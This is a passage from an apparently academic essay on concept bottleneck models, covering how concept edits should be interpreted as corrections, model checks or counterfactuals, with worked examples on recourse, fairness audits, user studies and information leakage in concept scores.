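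Allowing for user error is sensible for corrections but awkward for "what if" questions. Someone who asks about the smiling man without his smile deliberately enters a value that contradicts the photograph. The model would treat that value as a probable mistake and adjust the other concepts less.

### When the list of concepts is too short

A correction can spread only to variables the model contains. If the concept list lacks important features, designers often add unnamed "residual" variables that carry extra information from the image to the label. In earlier designs, correcting a concept left these variables unchanged, so they could still reflect the original mistake.

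Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the named concepts and the residual variables into one joint normal distribution. The conditioning formula is the same as in an SCBM, but R now includes the residual variables. When Marcou and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, this model reached 68.2 per cent accuracy before corrections, against 49.0 for an SCBM and 47.9 for a plain CBM. With all 22 concepts corrected, it exceeded 90 per cent, while a linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9.

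The residual variables can also make corrections useless. With 500 of them instead of the usual 20, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Marcou and colleagues restored the effect by adding a training term that penalises wrong labels when all the named concepts have their true values. Even so, part of a correction's effect passes through unnamed variables, so a user cannot check whether the changes in them make sense.

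### The smiling man as a piece of evidence

In the example population, half of all men smile. Suppose the encoder can tell from a photograph that the person is a man but not whether he is smiling, and a user reports that his cheekbones are not high. Smiling men without high cheekbones make up 9.6 per cent of the population, and unsmiling men without high cheekbones make up 16.8 per cent. The probability that he is smiling is therefore 0.096 / 0.264, or 0.36. When the cheekbones are not high, the label head outputs "attractive" if and only if the person is smiling, so the probability of "attractive" is also 0.36.

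This result is right if the change is a correction, because the user has learned something about the photograph and low cheekbones are evidence against a smile. A model that passed changes only from causes to effects would have left the probability of a smile at 0.5.

For the man who is smiling and has high cheekbones, a user might ask what the model would have output if his cheekbones had been lower. If we keep only his gender and condition on the new value, we again get 0.36. But lowering his cheekbones would not stop him from smiling, and the label head outputs "attractive" for everyone who smiles, so the prediction would certainly have stayed "attractive". Conditioning gives a lower probability because it uses the lower cheekbones as evidence that he is not smiling.

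The same procedure gives a more plausible answer to the question about the smile. Unsmiling men with high cheekbones make up 7.2 per cent of the population and those without make up 16.8 per cent, so the probability of "attractive" is 0.072 / 0.24 = 0.3.

| Change to the smiling man | Probability of "attractive" after an override | After conditioning on his gender and the new value | After changing the world |
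|---|---|---|---|
| cheekbones lowered | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| smile removed | 1 | 0.3 | between 0 and 0.5 |

The figure of 0.3 lies within the range that the data allow. It also matches the average effect of preventing men from smiling, but only because smiling affects the cheekbones and the two share no hidden cause. Conditioning uses neither fact, so it would give 0.3 even if they were false. Neither holds in Park's example, where a hidden cause, dressing up, links earrings and necklaces. Reporting earrings raises the probability of a necklace to 0.68, but handing out earrings at random would leave it at 0.5.

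Such mistakes could matter in medicine. Knee swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model that treats "no swelling" as evidence may lower its scores for bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and therefore lower the predicted grade. A patient who asked what would happen if a drug reduced the swelling might conclude that the drug would also repair the joint.

### How unique the answer is

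Conditioning has the advantage of avoiding the disagreements that produce the range of 0 to 0.5. Observationally equivalent models give the same value for every conditional probability, as long as the condition has a positive probability. The two accounts of how cheekbones respond to smiling both give 0.3 because both match the table of faces.

However, a user has to decide what else to condition on. The figure of 0.3 does not include the evidence in the photograph about the man's cheekbones, but the methods in this section use the photograph too. If the photograph favoured high cheekbones by 20 to 1, apart from anything it implied about the smile, the odds of high cheekbones for an unsmiling man would go from 0.072 : 0.168 to 1.44 : 0.168, and the probability of "attractive" would be 0.90. If the photograph left no doubt about the cheekbones, the probability would be 1, the same as for an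 override.

The condition can also have zero probability. If the image determines all three concepts, as Hwang and colleagues assume, this exact image never occurs with an unsmiling man, and the probability of "attractive" given both is undefined. An SCBM or a Latent Class CBM would still return a number, because neither gives any concept value a probability of exactly zero. But that number comes from the shape of distribution the designer chose. On CIFAR-10, the two models had similar accuracy before corrections (70.9 and 71.5 per cent), but the first few corrections lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other.

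### What its defenders can reply

The methods' designers can answer that they set out to make corrections more useful, and that their experiments test this. They call a correction an "intervention", but like Koh and colleagues they mean an edit inside the model. Correcting a misread photograph changes nothing in the world, so the direction of causation is irrelevant. I find this convincing, and for corrections it also counts against the third view, whose models would not revise a cause after the user corrected its effect.

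Supporters of this view can add that some "what if" questions are really about evidence. A user who asks what the model predicts for men who don't smile may want to know about such men in general. The model labels 30 per cent of them "attractive", and calculating that figure requires no causal assumptions.

Neither reply covers the user who means this particular man. Users could edit the learned covariances, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention, but this would not remove the backward links alone. Setting the covariance between smile and cheekbones to zero would remove the link in both directions, so removing the smile would then leave the cheekbones unchanged.

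A structural causal model can handle both uses. It can condition on a correction, which may change its estimates of causes as well as effects. For a question about a change, conditioning on the photograph is the first of the three steps. An SCBM lacks the equations needed for the other two.

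## Whether users are asking about the model or about the world

Someone who switches off the "smile" concept may be correcting a mistake, testing the label head or asking what would have happened to the man in the photograph if he had not been smiling. The right calculation depends on her purpose, which the software cannot determine from the click alone because the click is the same in each case.

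### Checking a model and correcting a mistake

An engineer who suspects that a knee model relies too heavily on swelling is asking about the model, so overriding its swelling concept is a suitable test. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (Li, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with a model that predicts heart failure from British patient records. Frequent hospital admissions do not cause heart failure, but they help to predict it, so one can lower the admissions concept and see how far the predicted risk falls. Li and colleagues call this a counterfactual "from the model's perspective".

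Their model also sorts patients into groups using additional, unnamed features. They suggest asking about a new concept value only if enough patients in the same group have it, so that the engineer avoids combinations that the data barely cover. In their toy example, 250 patients in a group have condition B and about ten have condition A, so it is more reasonable to ask about adding B to a record than about adding A.

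A radiologist who notices that the model has missed a bone spur is reporting a fact about the x-ray and wants the most accurate grade given that fact, so a model that treats her correction as evidence about the other concepts suits her best.

The same clinician may later ask what would happen if the patient's condition changed, which neither method is designed to answer. Li and colleagues open with a doctor who asks whether any intervention could reduce a patient's risk. Their admissions example does not answer her question. Turning the patient away would lower the number of admissions, and perhaps the predicted risk, but it would not protect the patient's heart.

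### What a refused applicant should change

People refused a loan usually want to know what they can do about it. Researchers call the actions that would reverse such a decision "algorithmic recourse". A common form of explanation gives an applicant the set of features closest to her own that the model would have accepted. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this shows her which features she needs but not how to acquire them.

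In one of their examples, a lender's model adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her total is $200,000. To get the loan, she needs either a salary of $100,000 with the same balance or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary.

But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary. Their balance is 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects it. We can work out the effect of a smaller pay rise in the usual three steps:

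1. **Abduction:** 30 per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so U must be $2,500.
2. **Action:** her salary becomes $85,000.
3. **Prediction:** her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her total becomes $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough. The explanation that holds her balance fixed gives the required rise as $25,000, because it leaves out the savings a higher salary would bring.

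Freezing the other features can also lead to advice that does not work. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing where to plant rice using a model that predicts yield. An explanation might recommend a higher site, with temperature and everything else unchanged. But if a site 100 metres higher is 1 °C cooler, the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following such an explanation is certain to produce the features it describes only if the features acted on do not causally affect any others.

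Karimi and colleagues also tested the idea on German credit records. The model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer, and the explanation with frozen features amounted to waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $1,138 instead of $1,938, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the standard recommendations required on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures assume that the causal equations, which they fitted to the same kind of records, are correct.

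The method gives a single answer because it makes strong assumptions. The designer has to know the equations, no hidden factor can affect more than one feature, and U has to be recoverable from what the designer observes. The example of the smiling man failed this last condition because his cheekbones were recorded only as yes or no. U also has to stay the same in future, but an applicant who moves to an expensive city for a better salary may save less than before.

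Even then, the lender has to specify how an action changes the world. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 pay rise and a $2,500 gift. If she keeps saving as usual, her balance grows by $1,500 from the rise and $2,500 from the gift, and her total is exactly $225,000. But if the lender treats the gift as an intervention that sets her balance to $27,500 regardless of what she earns, her total is only $217,500. Karimi and colleagues allow for both kinds of intervention and leave the choice to someone who understands what the variables mean.

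### Whether a protected trait made a difference

An auditor may want to know whether a hiring model treats women worse than men. Gender can affect a score directly, because the model uses it, or indirectly, through something else that gender affects. Let S(g, h) be the score of a person with gender *g* and work history *h*, and let H_m and H_w be the histories that the same person would have had as a man and as a woman. The effects of being a woman rather than a man, averaged over people, are:

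- **Direct effect:** S(woman, H_m) − S(man, H_m)
- **Indirect effect:** S(man, H_w) − S(man, H_m)
- **Total effect:** S(woman, H_w) − S(man, H_m)

Suppose 80 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have an unbroken work history, and gender causes the whole difference, for instance because women more often stop work to look after children. The table compares three ways of scoring applicants.

| Scoring rule | Average for men | Average for women | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
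|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, plus 50 for an unbroken history | 60 | 45 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| 20 points, plus 50 for an unbroken history and 15 for being a woman | 60 | 60 | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| 60 points, minus 15 for being a woman | 60 | 45 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Overriding the gender score while leaving work history unchanged measures the direct effect of gender. An auditor who relies on overrides would approve the first rule and object to the second. An auditor who asks what would have happened if the applicants had been of the other gender would object to the first and approve the second. The first and third rules have the same total effect, even though the third uses gender and the first does not.

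The right verdict depends on whether the employer should answer for differences that arise through work history. An employer might defend the first rule if an unbroken history matters for the job. But an indirect effect can also be unfair, as when the biased manager in De Felice and colleagues' example counts attractive people as qualified. Many legal systems distinguish treating people differently because of a trait from applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, though these categories don't exactly match direct and indirect effects.

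The two readings differ even more for an individual. Under the first rule, a woman with a break in her work history scores 20, and overriding her gender leaves the score at 20. But 80 per cent of people would have an unbroken history as a man and 50 per cent would as a woman, so at least 30 per cent would have one as a man but not as a woman. They make up at least 60 per cent of the people who would have a break as a woman. The probability that this woman would have scored 70 as a man is therefore between 60 and 100 per cent.

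Overriding the gender score can also miss part of the model's use of gender. If the "confident speaker" score partly encodes gender because of leakage, changing the gender score does not remove that information. An auditor who finds no direct effect has therefore tested only the named concept, and the applicant's gender may still affect the label in other ways.

### How people use corrections

Most experiments on corrections simulate the user. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two studies of real people, 705 in total, recruited online. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

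Bogani and colleagues assigned people to one of four conditions. Some worked alone, some saw the model's label, some also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and some could switch those concepts on and off and watch the label update.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
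| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped with emails, but they did not differ significantly overall. For sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no support. Being able to change the concepts added little on average, partly because over a third of the people who had this option never used it. When they were excluded, accuracy on sparrows in that condition rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the label-only condition. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the option may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding non-users from the email study made no comparable difference.

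People mostly changed concepts the model had got wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. With emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Participants classified sparrows more accurately when they had changed at least one concept (88 against 79 per cent), but the difference was not significant for emails.

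Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people to play Blackjack with advice from a CBM. Users changed concepts with sliders. Their changes often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's labels, except in Blackjack when the model was inaccurate to begin with. These results are less encouraging than those from the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues. Real users choose which concepts to change, and sometimes change them wrongly or just to see what happens.

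### Which question users think they are asking

No published study of CBMs appears to have tested which reading users assume. Bogani and colleagues told participants that they could change concepts to see how the classification responded, and should change any concept they disagreed with. Participants preferred to change wrongly detected concepts, which suggests that many were making corrections. But a click on a correct concept could have been a mistake, a disagreement or a "what if" question.

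Furby and colleagues sorted the changes by apparent purpose. They counted a change as error correction if the user moved a concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1. They counted every other change as feature adjustment, which includes exploring the model and expressing uncertainty. The clinicians made 48 corrections and 45 adjustments. In Blackjack, corrections made up 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate model and 72 of the 159 changes to the inaccurate one, so a larger share of changes seems to have been exploratory when there was less to correct.

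This method cannot identify questions about the world. If a user sets "smile" to 0 once to find out what would have happened if the man had kept a straight face, the method would count this as correcting an error. A user who moves a slider back and forth may be exploring the model or thinking about the man.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of system. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, told participants about an AI system that predicted whether a man called Tom earned at least £30,000. Some participants also read explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants then rated how well each feature went along with a high salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom change it to earn more.

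The explanations made people more willing to recommend the changes than the prediction alone did. They did not significantly affect how strongly people thought the features were associated with salary. So participants took a sentence about the system's prediction as a reason to act in the world, even though it explicitly mentioned the system. The effect appeared in two experiments, with 93 and 271 people.

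In the second experiment, some participants also read a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations do not show what causes a higher salary. Their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no explanation. The note lowered ratings for almost all the features, which included a master's degree and an office plant. It made people more cautious, but gave no information about which changes would help Tom.

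Other studies test only whether people understand the system. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants saw a series of decisions with explanations and then predicted the system's decisions in new cases. Someone could predict these decisions well and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to change in their own life.

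### The case for describing only the model

People who favour overrides can reply that a misunderstanding is no reason to change what an explanation describes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that methods that divide a prediction among its input features do not calculate causal effects on the world, and that anyone who wants a causal interpretation needs a separate, explicit causal model.

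Keeping the scoring rule separate from assumptions about customers' behaviour has practical advantages. A lender can check its rule exactly, but the claim that customers save 30 per cent of their salary is an estimate and may be wrong for any one customer. The applicant probably knows better than the lender what she would do with a pay rise. If the lender told her the full rule, she could work out that an extra $10,000 would be enough.

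That works when the rule is as simple as salary plus five times the balance. With a complicated model, an applicant who learns only that earning $100,000 would have been enough cannot work out the effect of earning $85,000 and saving more. The explanation is correct about the model but does not answer her question. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", which would at least make them less likely to sound like advice.

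Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose a compromise in which the provider adds a plain-language card stating what the user can and cannot conclude. Their example advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice still holds if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. Her housing does not affect it, but a change in her job or number of dependants might.

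This card describes only the model, but it covers what someone needs to know before acting. Without it, an applicant might assume that the advice would still hold two years later, when she was older and had a different job. The card does not predict whether following the advice would change her other features, so she has to judge that herself.

### What a system would have to tell its users

Each reading requires different information alongside the answer.

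| What the user is doing | Suitable calculation | What the system should tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Checking what a model relies on | Override | which concepts stayed fixed, what value stood for "absent", and whether the data contain similar cases |
| Correcting a misread input | Update based on new evidence | which other scores changed, and that these changes are revised estimates rather than effects of an action |
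| Deciding what to change | Effect of an action in the world | the causal assumptions, what else would change, and how long the advice should remain valid |
| Auditing for a protected trait | Direct, indirect or total effect | which of these effects the figure measures, and which features carry the indirect effect |

For the last two uses, the system should also make clear whether a figure describes one person or an average, and give a range if the data and assumptions do not determine a single value.

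Few people would read all this before every click. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, suggest mentioning a limit only when a user asks a question that the limit affects. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation did not answer a question, participants often relied on their own assumptions. For example, seven of them assumed that the features in the smallest change that would have improved the outcome were the ones that had mattered most for the original decision. Further explanations did not reliably correct this, and some participants treated the additional information as confirmation.

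Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation cannot support a conclusion, explains why, and provides an explanation that can. In a study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. When a user changes a concept, a CBM's interface could similarly ask whether she is correcting the model's prediction of that concept or imagining a change to the input. If she is imagining a change, it could also ask whether the other concepts should stay as they are.

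## Whether a concept is defined well enough to be changed

An interface could let a user specify exactly which question she has in mind and still give her a misleading answer. When she switches off "smile", she assumes that the number labelled "smile" represents only smiling, and that "had he smiled" and "had he not smiled" each describe a single change. All four views rely on both assumptions, and either can be false.

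### How a score for an irrelevant concept can predict the label

Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concept is "is a 4". The images show only 0s, 2s, 7s and 9s, so the true value of the concept is "no" for every image. A label head that received the true values could not distinguish odd digits from even ones.

A concept encoder outputs a probability, however, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores in this table are invented.

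| Digit | True value of "is a 4" | Encoder's score | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.001 | even |
| 2 | no | 0.004 | even |
| 7 | no | 0.02 | odd |
| 9 | no | 0.08 | odd |

Every score rounds correctly to "no", but a label head that outputs "odd" for any score above 0.01 still labels every digit correctly. Measuring how accurately the encoder predicts the concept would not reveal this leakage.

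Leakage can also make an override change more than the concept's name suggests. A user who looks at a 9 and enters 0 for "is a 4" is only confirming the encoder's prediction. But the override lowers the score from 0.08 to 0, and the label changes from "odd" to "even".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran a real version of this test. They used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits. They trained the encoder before the label head, so the odd/even labels did not affect the encoder's training. The label head still told odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

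Their explanation is that a score reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between 4s and other digits, and so contains information about where the image lies among all the others. In their data, the "is a 4" score was correlated (−0.72) with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Meaningless concepts, which they made by dividing the space of images at random, also leaked information, and leakage grew with the number of concepts. A doctor who finds that the score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease therefore cannot conclude that tremors themselves do.

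Joint training makes the problem worse because it also trains the encoder to help predict the label. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee x-ray models on one concept at a time. Across the ten concepts, the jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades. Predicting the grade from the radiologists' true value for the same concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. A model's concept score can only predict the grade better than the true value does if the score contains information beyond that concept. With independent or sequential training, the errors were 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those from the true values.

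Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph affected each score. The score for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not respond to the legs. The researchers caution that these mapping methods may not suit CBMs. The labels may also explain part of the result, because they describe the species, so anything that identifies the species helps to predict leg colour.

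A short list of concepts also encourages leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the label is "yes" if at least two of three numbers are positive, and the three concepts are whether each number is positive. They then left out one concept. The true values of the other two determine the label only when they agree, so predicting from them alone gives a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained model with those two concepts scored 0.999, so its concept scores must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit did not solve this, because the unit did not reliably represent the missing concept.

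Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label head removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the label. Unrounded scores still predicted the label well, but rounding them reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even after rounding, a modest number of meaningless concepts could together capture a surprising amount about an image, much as a series of yes-or-no answers can narrow down a location.

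### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms that earlier work distinguished:

- Task leakage, where I(score; label) > I(true concept; label).
- Leakage between concepts, where I(score for one concept; another concept) > I(true value of the one; the other).

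In the digit example, the true value of "is a 4" never varies, so it provides 0 bits of information about the label. If odd and even digits are equally common, the score provides 1 bit, which fully determines the label. A smile score that predicted gender better than smiling does would be leakage between concepts.

Continuous scores make these quantities hard to compute, so researchers estimate them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* trains two classifiers to predict a feature missing from the concept list. One receives only the true concepts, and the other also receives the model's scores. The measure is the share of the feature's uncertainty that the scores remove beyond what the concepts explain.

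For features relevant to the label, this share was 18.1 per cent in a standard CBM on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, and 3.8 per cent on birds. The CBM also retained information about features irrelevant to the label. On Shapes3D, its scores removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation.

### Why predicting a concept does not confine a score to it

The paper traces leakage to the training objective. Training rewards a CBM for producing a smile score that shows whether the person is smiling, but doesn't penalise any other information in the score. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image. For example, an encoder could add hair colour by outputting 0.91 for smiling people with dark hair and 0.92 for smiling people with fair hair, and both scores would count as correct.

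This undermines overrides, because the percentile rule uses the same number for everyone. If the smile score also encodes hair colour, the right number for "no smile" might be 0.01 for one person and 0.02 for another. The paper also points out that inverting the function that turns scores into probabilities cannot replace the percentile rule, because it ignores how often each score occurs and so violates Bayes' rule.

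Its remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a third term to the training loss. Leaving out constant factors, the model minimises

label loss + β Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(x), cⱼ ) + γ Σⱼ ( gⱼ(x) − tⱼ )²

where *tⱼ* is 3 if concept *j* is present and −3 if it is absent. The new term pulls the scores of all smiling faces towards the same number, whatever their hair colour. The model also adds random noise to the scores, so small differences between them carry little information. A user who wants to override a concept enters 3 or −3.

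The table compares a standard CBM with a Minimal CBM that uses the largest γ in the experiments. MPI3D consists of images of a robot arm holding objects.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard CBM | Leakage, Minimal CBM | Label accuracy, standard CBM | Label accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
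| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two rows, the label is an object's shape, and the named concepts contain very little information about it. The standard CBM's near-perfect accuracy on these tasks therefore came from leakage, and the remedy's poor results there do not show that it failed. A user who inspected the standard CBM's concepts could not have told how it recognised the shapes.

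A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With a smaller γ, measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5 per cent, yet the Minimal CBM still predicted the shape perfectly. Its scores must have contained information about the shape, a feature the measure did not cover.

On CIFAR-10, the remedy removed hardly any leakage. One likely reason is that some photographs don't show clearly whether a concept is present. If a photograph suggests a 70 per cent chance that it is, the new term is smallest at a score of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so the score still depends on how clearly the photograph shows the concept, which is the kind of information that leaked in the digit example.

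Corrections worked better in Minimal CBMs with a small or medium γ than in the other models. A standard CBM sometimes made more errors as a simulated user corrected more concepts. On animal photographs, where all the models leaked little, corrections affected them almost identically. This supports the idea that leakage makes corrections less effective.

### Concept embeddings and overrides that change too little

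Concept embedding models keep the extra information deliberately. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, describe how they work. As in the Causal CGM, each concept has a presence vector, c⁺, and an absence vector, c⁻. If *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the label head receives the mixture

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

An override replaces *p* with 1 or 0, so the label head receives only c⁺ or only c⁻.

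Suppose the smiling man's photograph yields c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (−2, 1) and p = 0.9. The mixture is (1.6, 1), and switching off the smile changes it to (−2, 1). The second number stays the same because it is the same in both vectors. If it encodes his hair colour, this is what the user wants, since she asked only about the smile. But if it encodes the creases that smiling makes around his eyes, the override removes only part of the evidence of a smile that the label head receives.

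Embeddings can retain a lot of information. In the Minimal CBM tests, embedding models leaked 43.2 per cent on MPI3D, more than an ordinary network with no concepts (35.0 per cent). On Shapes3D, however, they leaked slightly less than a standard CBM.

To make embedding models respond to corrections, designers randomly substitute true concept values during training. The model by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also learns which concept to ask an expert about next, and its training penalises a wrong label more heavily after more corrections. This training teaches the label head to use the switch between the two vectors, but it does not remove information about the smile from c⁻, because when the true value is "smiling", training puts in c⁺ instead of c⁻.

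### Whether leakage can be harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model without leakage cannot make up for the gaps. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6 per cent of the birds.

He calls leakage benign if the model's internal representation meets two conditions:

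- Sufficiency: the part of the representation outside the named concepts contains everything in the image that bears on the label and that the concepts miss. In symbols, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where Y is the label, R the unnamed part, C the true concepts and X the image, and the bar means "given".
- Localisation: whatever a concept adds to the prediction sits in the part that an override replaces. The component for a concept should provide as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept does given the other true concepts.

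To encourage both, he penalises wrong labels when all the named concepts have their true values. He tried this on a model with the same 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds and predicted the named concepts about as well as the CBM without leakage.

It also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the label head. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those in the CBM without leakage. Two CBMs without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the figure was only 2.0. So a model can leak heavily and still rely on its named concepts.

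Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions are still not enough to make true corrections safe. We restate the example from their proof with knees. A severity score gives 1 point for a bone spur and 10 for a cyst, but only "bone spur" is a named concept. An unnamed unit is 1 if the encoder's bone-spur score differs from the true cyst value (1 if present, 0 if absent), and 0 if they match. The label head infers a cyst whenever the bone-spur score differs from the unnamed unit.

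Now take a patient with a bone spur and no cyst, whose true severity is 1.

1. The encoder misses the spur and outputs 0. There is no cyst either, so the unnamed unit is 0.
2. The label head finds that the two numbers match and infers that there is no cyst. It outputs 0, which is wrong by 1 point.
3. A radiologist corrects the bone-spur score to 1. The unnamed unit stays at 0.
4. The two numbers now differ, so the label head infers a cyst and outputs 11, which is wrong by 10 points.

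If the encoder is wrong about 1 per cent of spurs, correcting them raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds more closely as the encoder's mistakes become rarer. Making the cyst worth more points increases the harm without limit.

Few real models are likely to use such a perverse code, but the bird experiments by Verghese and colleagues suggest that milder versions occur. Setting concepts to their true values did more harm in models whose concept lists left out more of the relevant information. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty helped when all 50 concepts were corrected, changing a 0.0198 rise in average loss to a 0.0019 fall. Partial corrections remained risky because the penalty applies only when all the concepts have their true values. Part of the difficulty is that unnamed units stay fixed after a correction, so Residual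 Stochastic CBMs update them.

Leakage that is harmless for corrections may still distort the answer to a "what if" question. When someone switches off the smile concept for a photograph of a smiling man, the 500 unnamed units still represent a smiling man, and the label head was never trained on such contradictory inputs.

### When a person's word fits a model's score

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask when a person can safely use her own word for a model's score. Suppose she had a knob for each feature of an object, such as its size and colour, and could watch the scores as she turned the knobs. The scores are aligned with her concepts if they meet two conditions. First, each score depends on only one feature, so it stays the same while that feature is fixed, however much the others change. Second, as she turns that feature's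 knob steadily up, the score on average moves in only one direction.

Both conditions matter. If a score depended only on size but jumped up and down as the object grew, she could not say what a high value means. Leakage breaks the other condition. In one of their examples, an encoder learns shape and size from images in which the object is always in the centre. When the object then moves towards a corner, its shape and size scores predict its position. The training images could not have exposed this, because the position never varied in them.

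Alignment requires the smiling man's cheekbone score to rise if smiling raises his cheekbones, but to stay the same if only his mouth moves. Photographs that varied the smile while the cheekbones stayed the same would test this. That test would be more demanding than measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs, where smiles and raised cheekbones usually occur together.

Marconato and colleagues also stress that alignment depends on the person. A doctor may find the term "intraepithelial" indispensable in an explanation that her patient can't understand. Even a familiar word such as "attractive" may mean something different to a user than it did to the annotators.

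Some researchers try to guarantee that a model's concepts match the intended ones. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, give the example of a model that learns "cow" from Swiss photographs and associates it with mountains. Their method uses existing techniques to separate the underlying causes of variation in unlabelled images, then matches each cause to a named concept using a small set of labelled examples. They prove that, with enough labels, the matching is correct with high probability.

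The guarantee depends on the first step having separated the causes, and on the causes not being too strongly correlated in the labelled data. It also assumes that each concept corresponds to one underlying cause or to a known type of group of causes. This last assumption may fit the position of an object in a simulated scene better than a smile, which combines movements of the mouth, cheeks and eyes.

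### One word for several changes

A polite smile may move little more than the corners of the mouth, while a broad one may also lift the cheeks. Suppose that half of the smiles in the example population are polite and half are broad, and that high cheekbones go with 40 per cent of the polite smiles and 80 per cent of the broad ones. High cheekbones then go with 60 per cent of all smiles, as the example has assumed so far.

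Suppose a label head outputs "attractive" only for people who both smile and have high cheekbones, and we have a perfect model of the face of an unsmiling man with low cheekbones, including every equation and every unobserved factor. According to this model, a broad smile would raise his cheekbones and a polite one would not, so the output would be "attractive" only if he smiled broadly. Even with complete knowledge of his face, we can't give a single answer to what the output would have been had he smiled, because the question doesn't specify which smile.

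Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this problem with total cholesterol, which is essentially the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL increases the risk of heart disease and HDL reduces it. Someone with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180. Raising the total to 200 could mean adding 20 to either kind, with opposite effects on that risk. A researcher who had measured only the total would not know that "raise cholesterol by 20" described two different changes.

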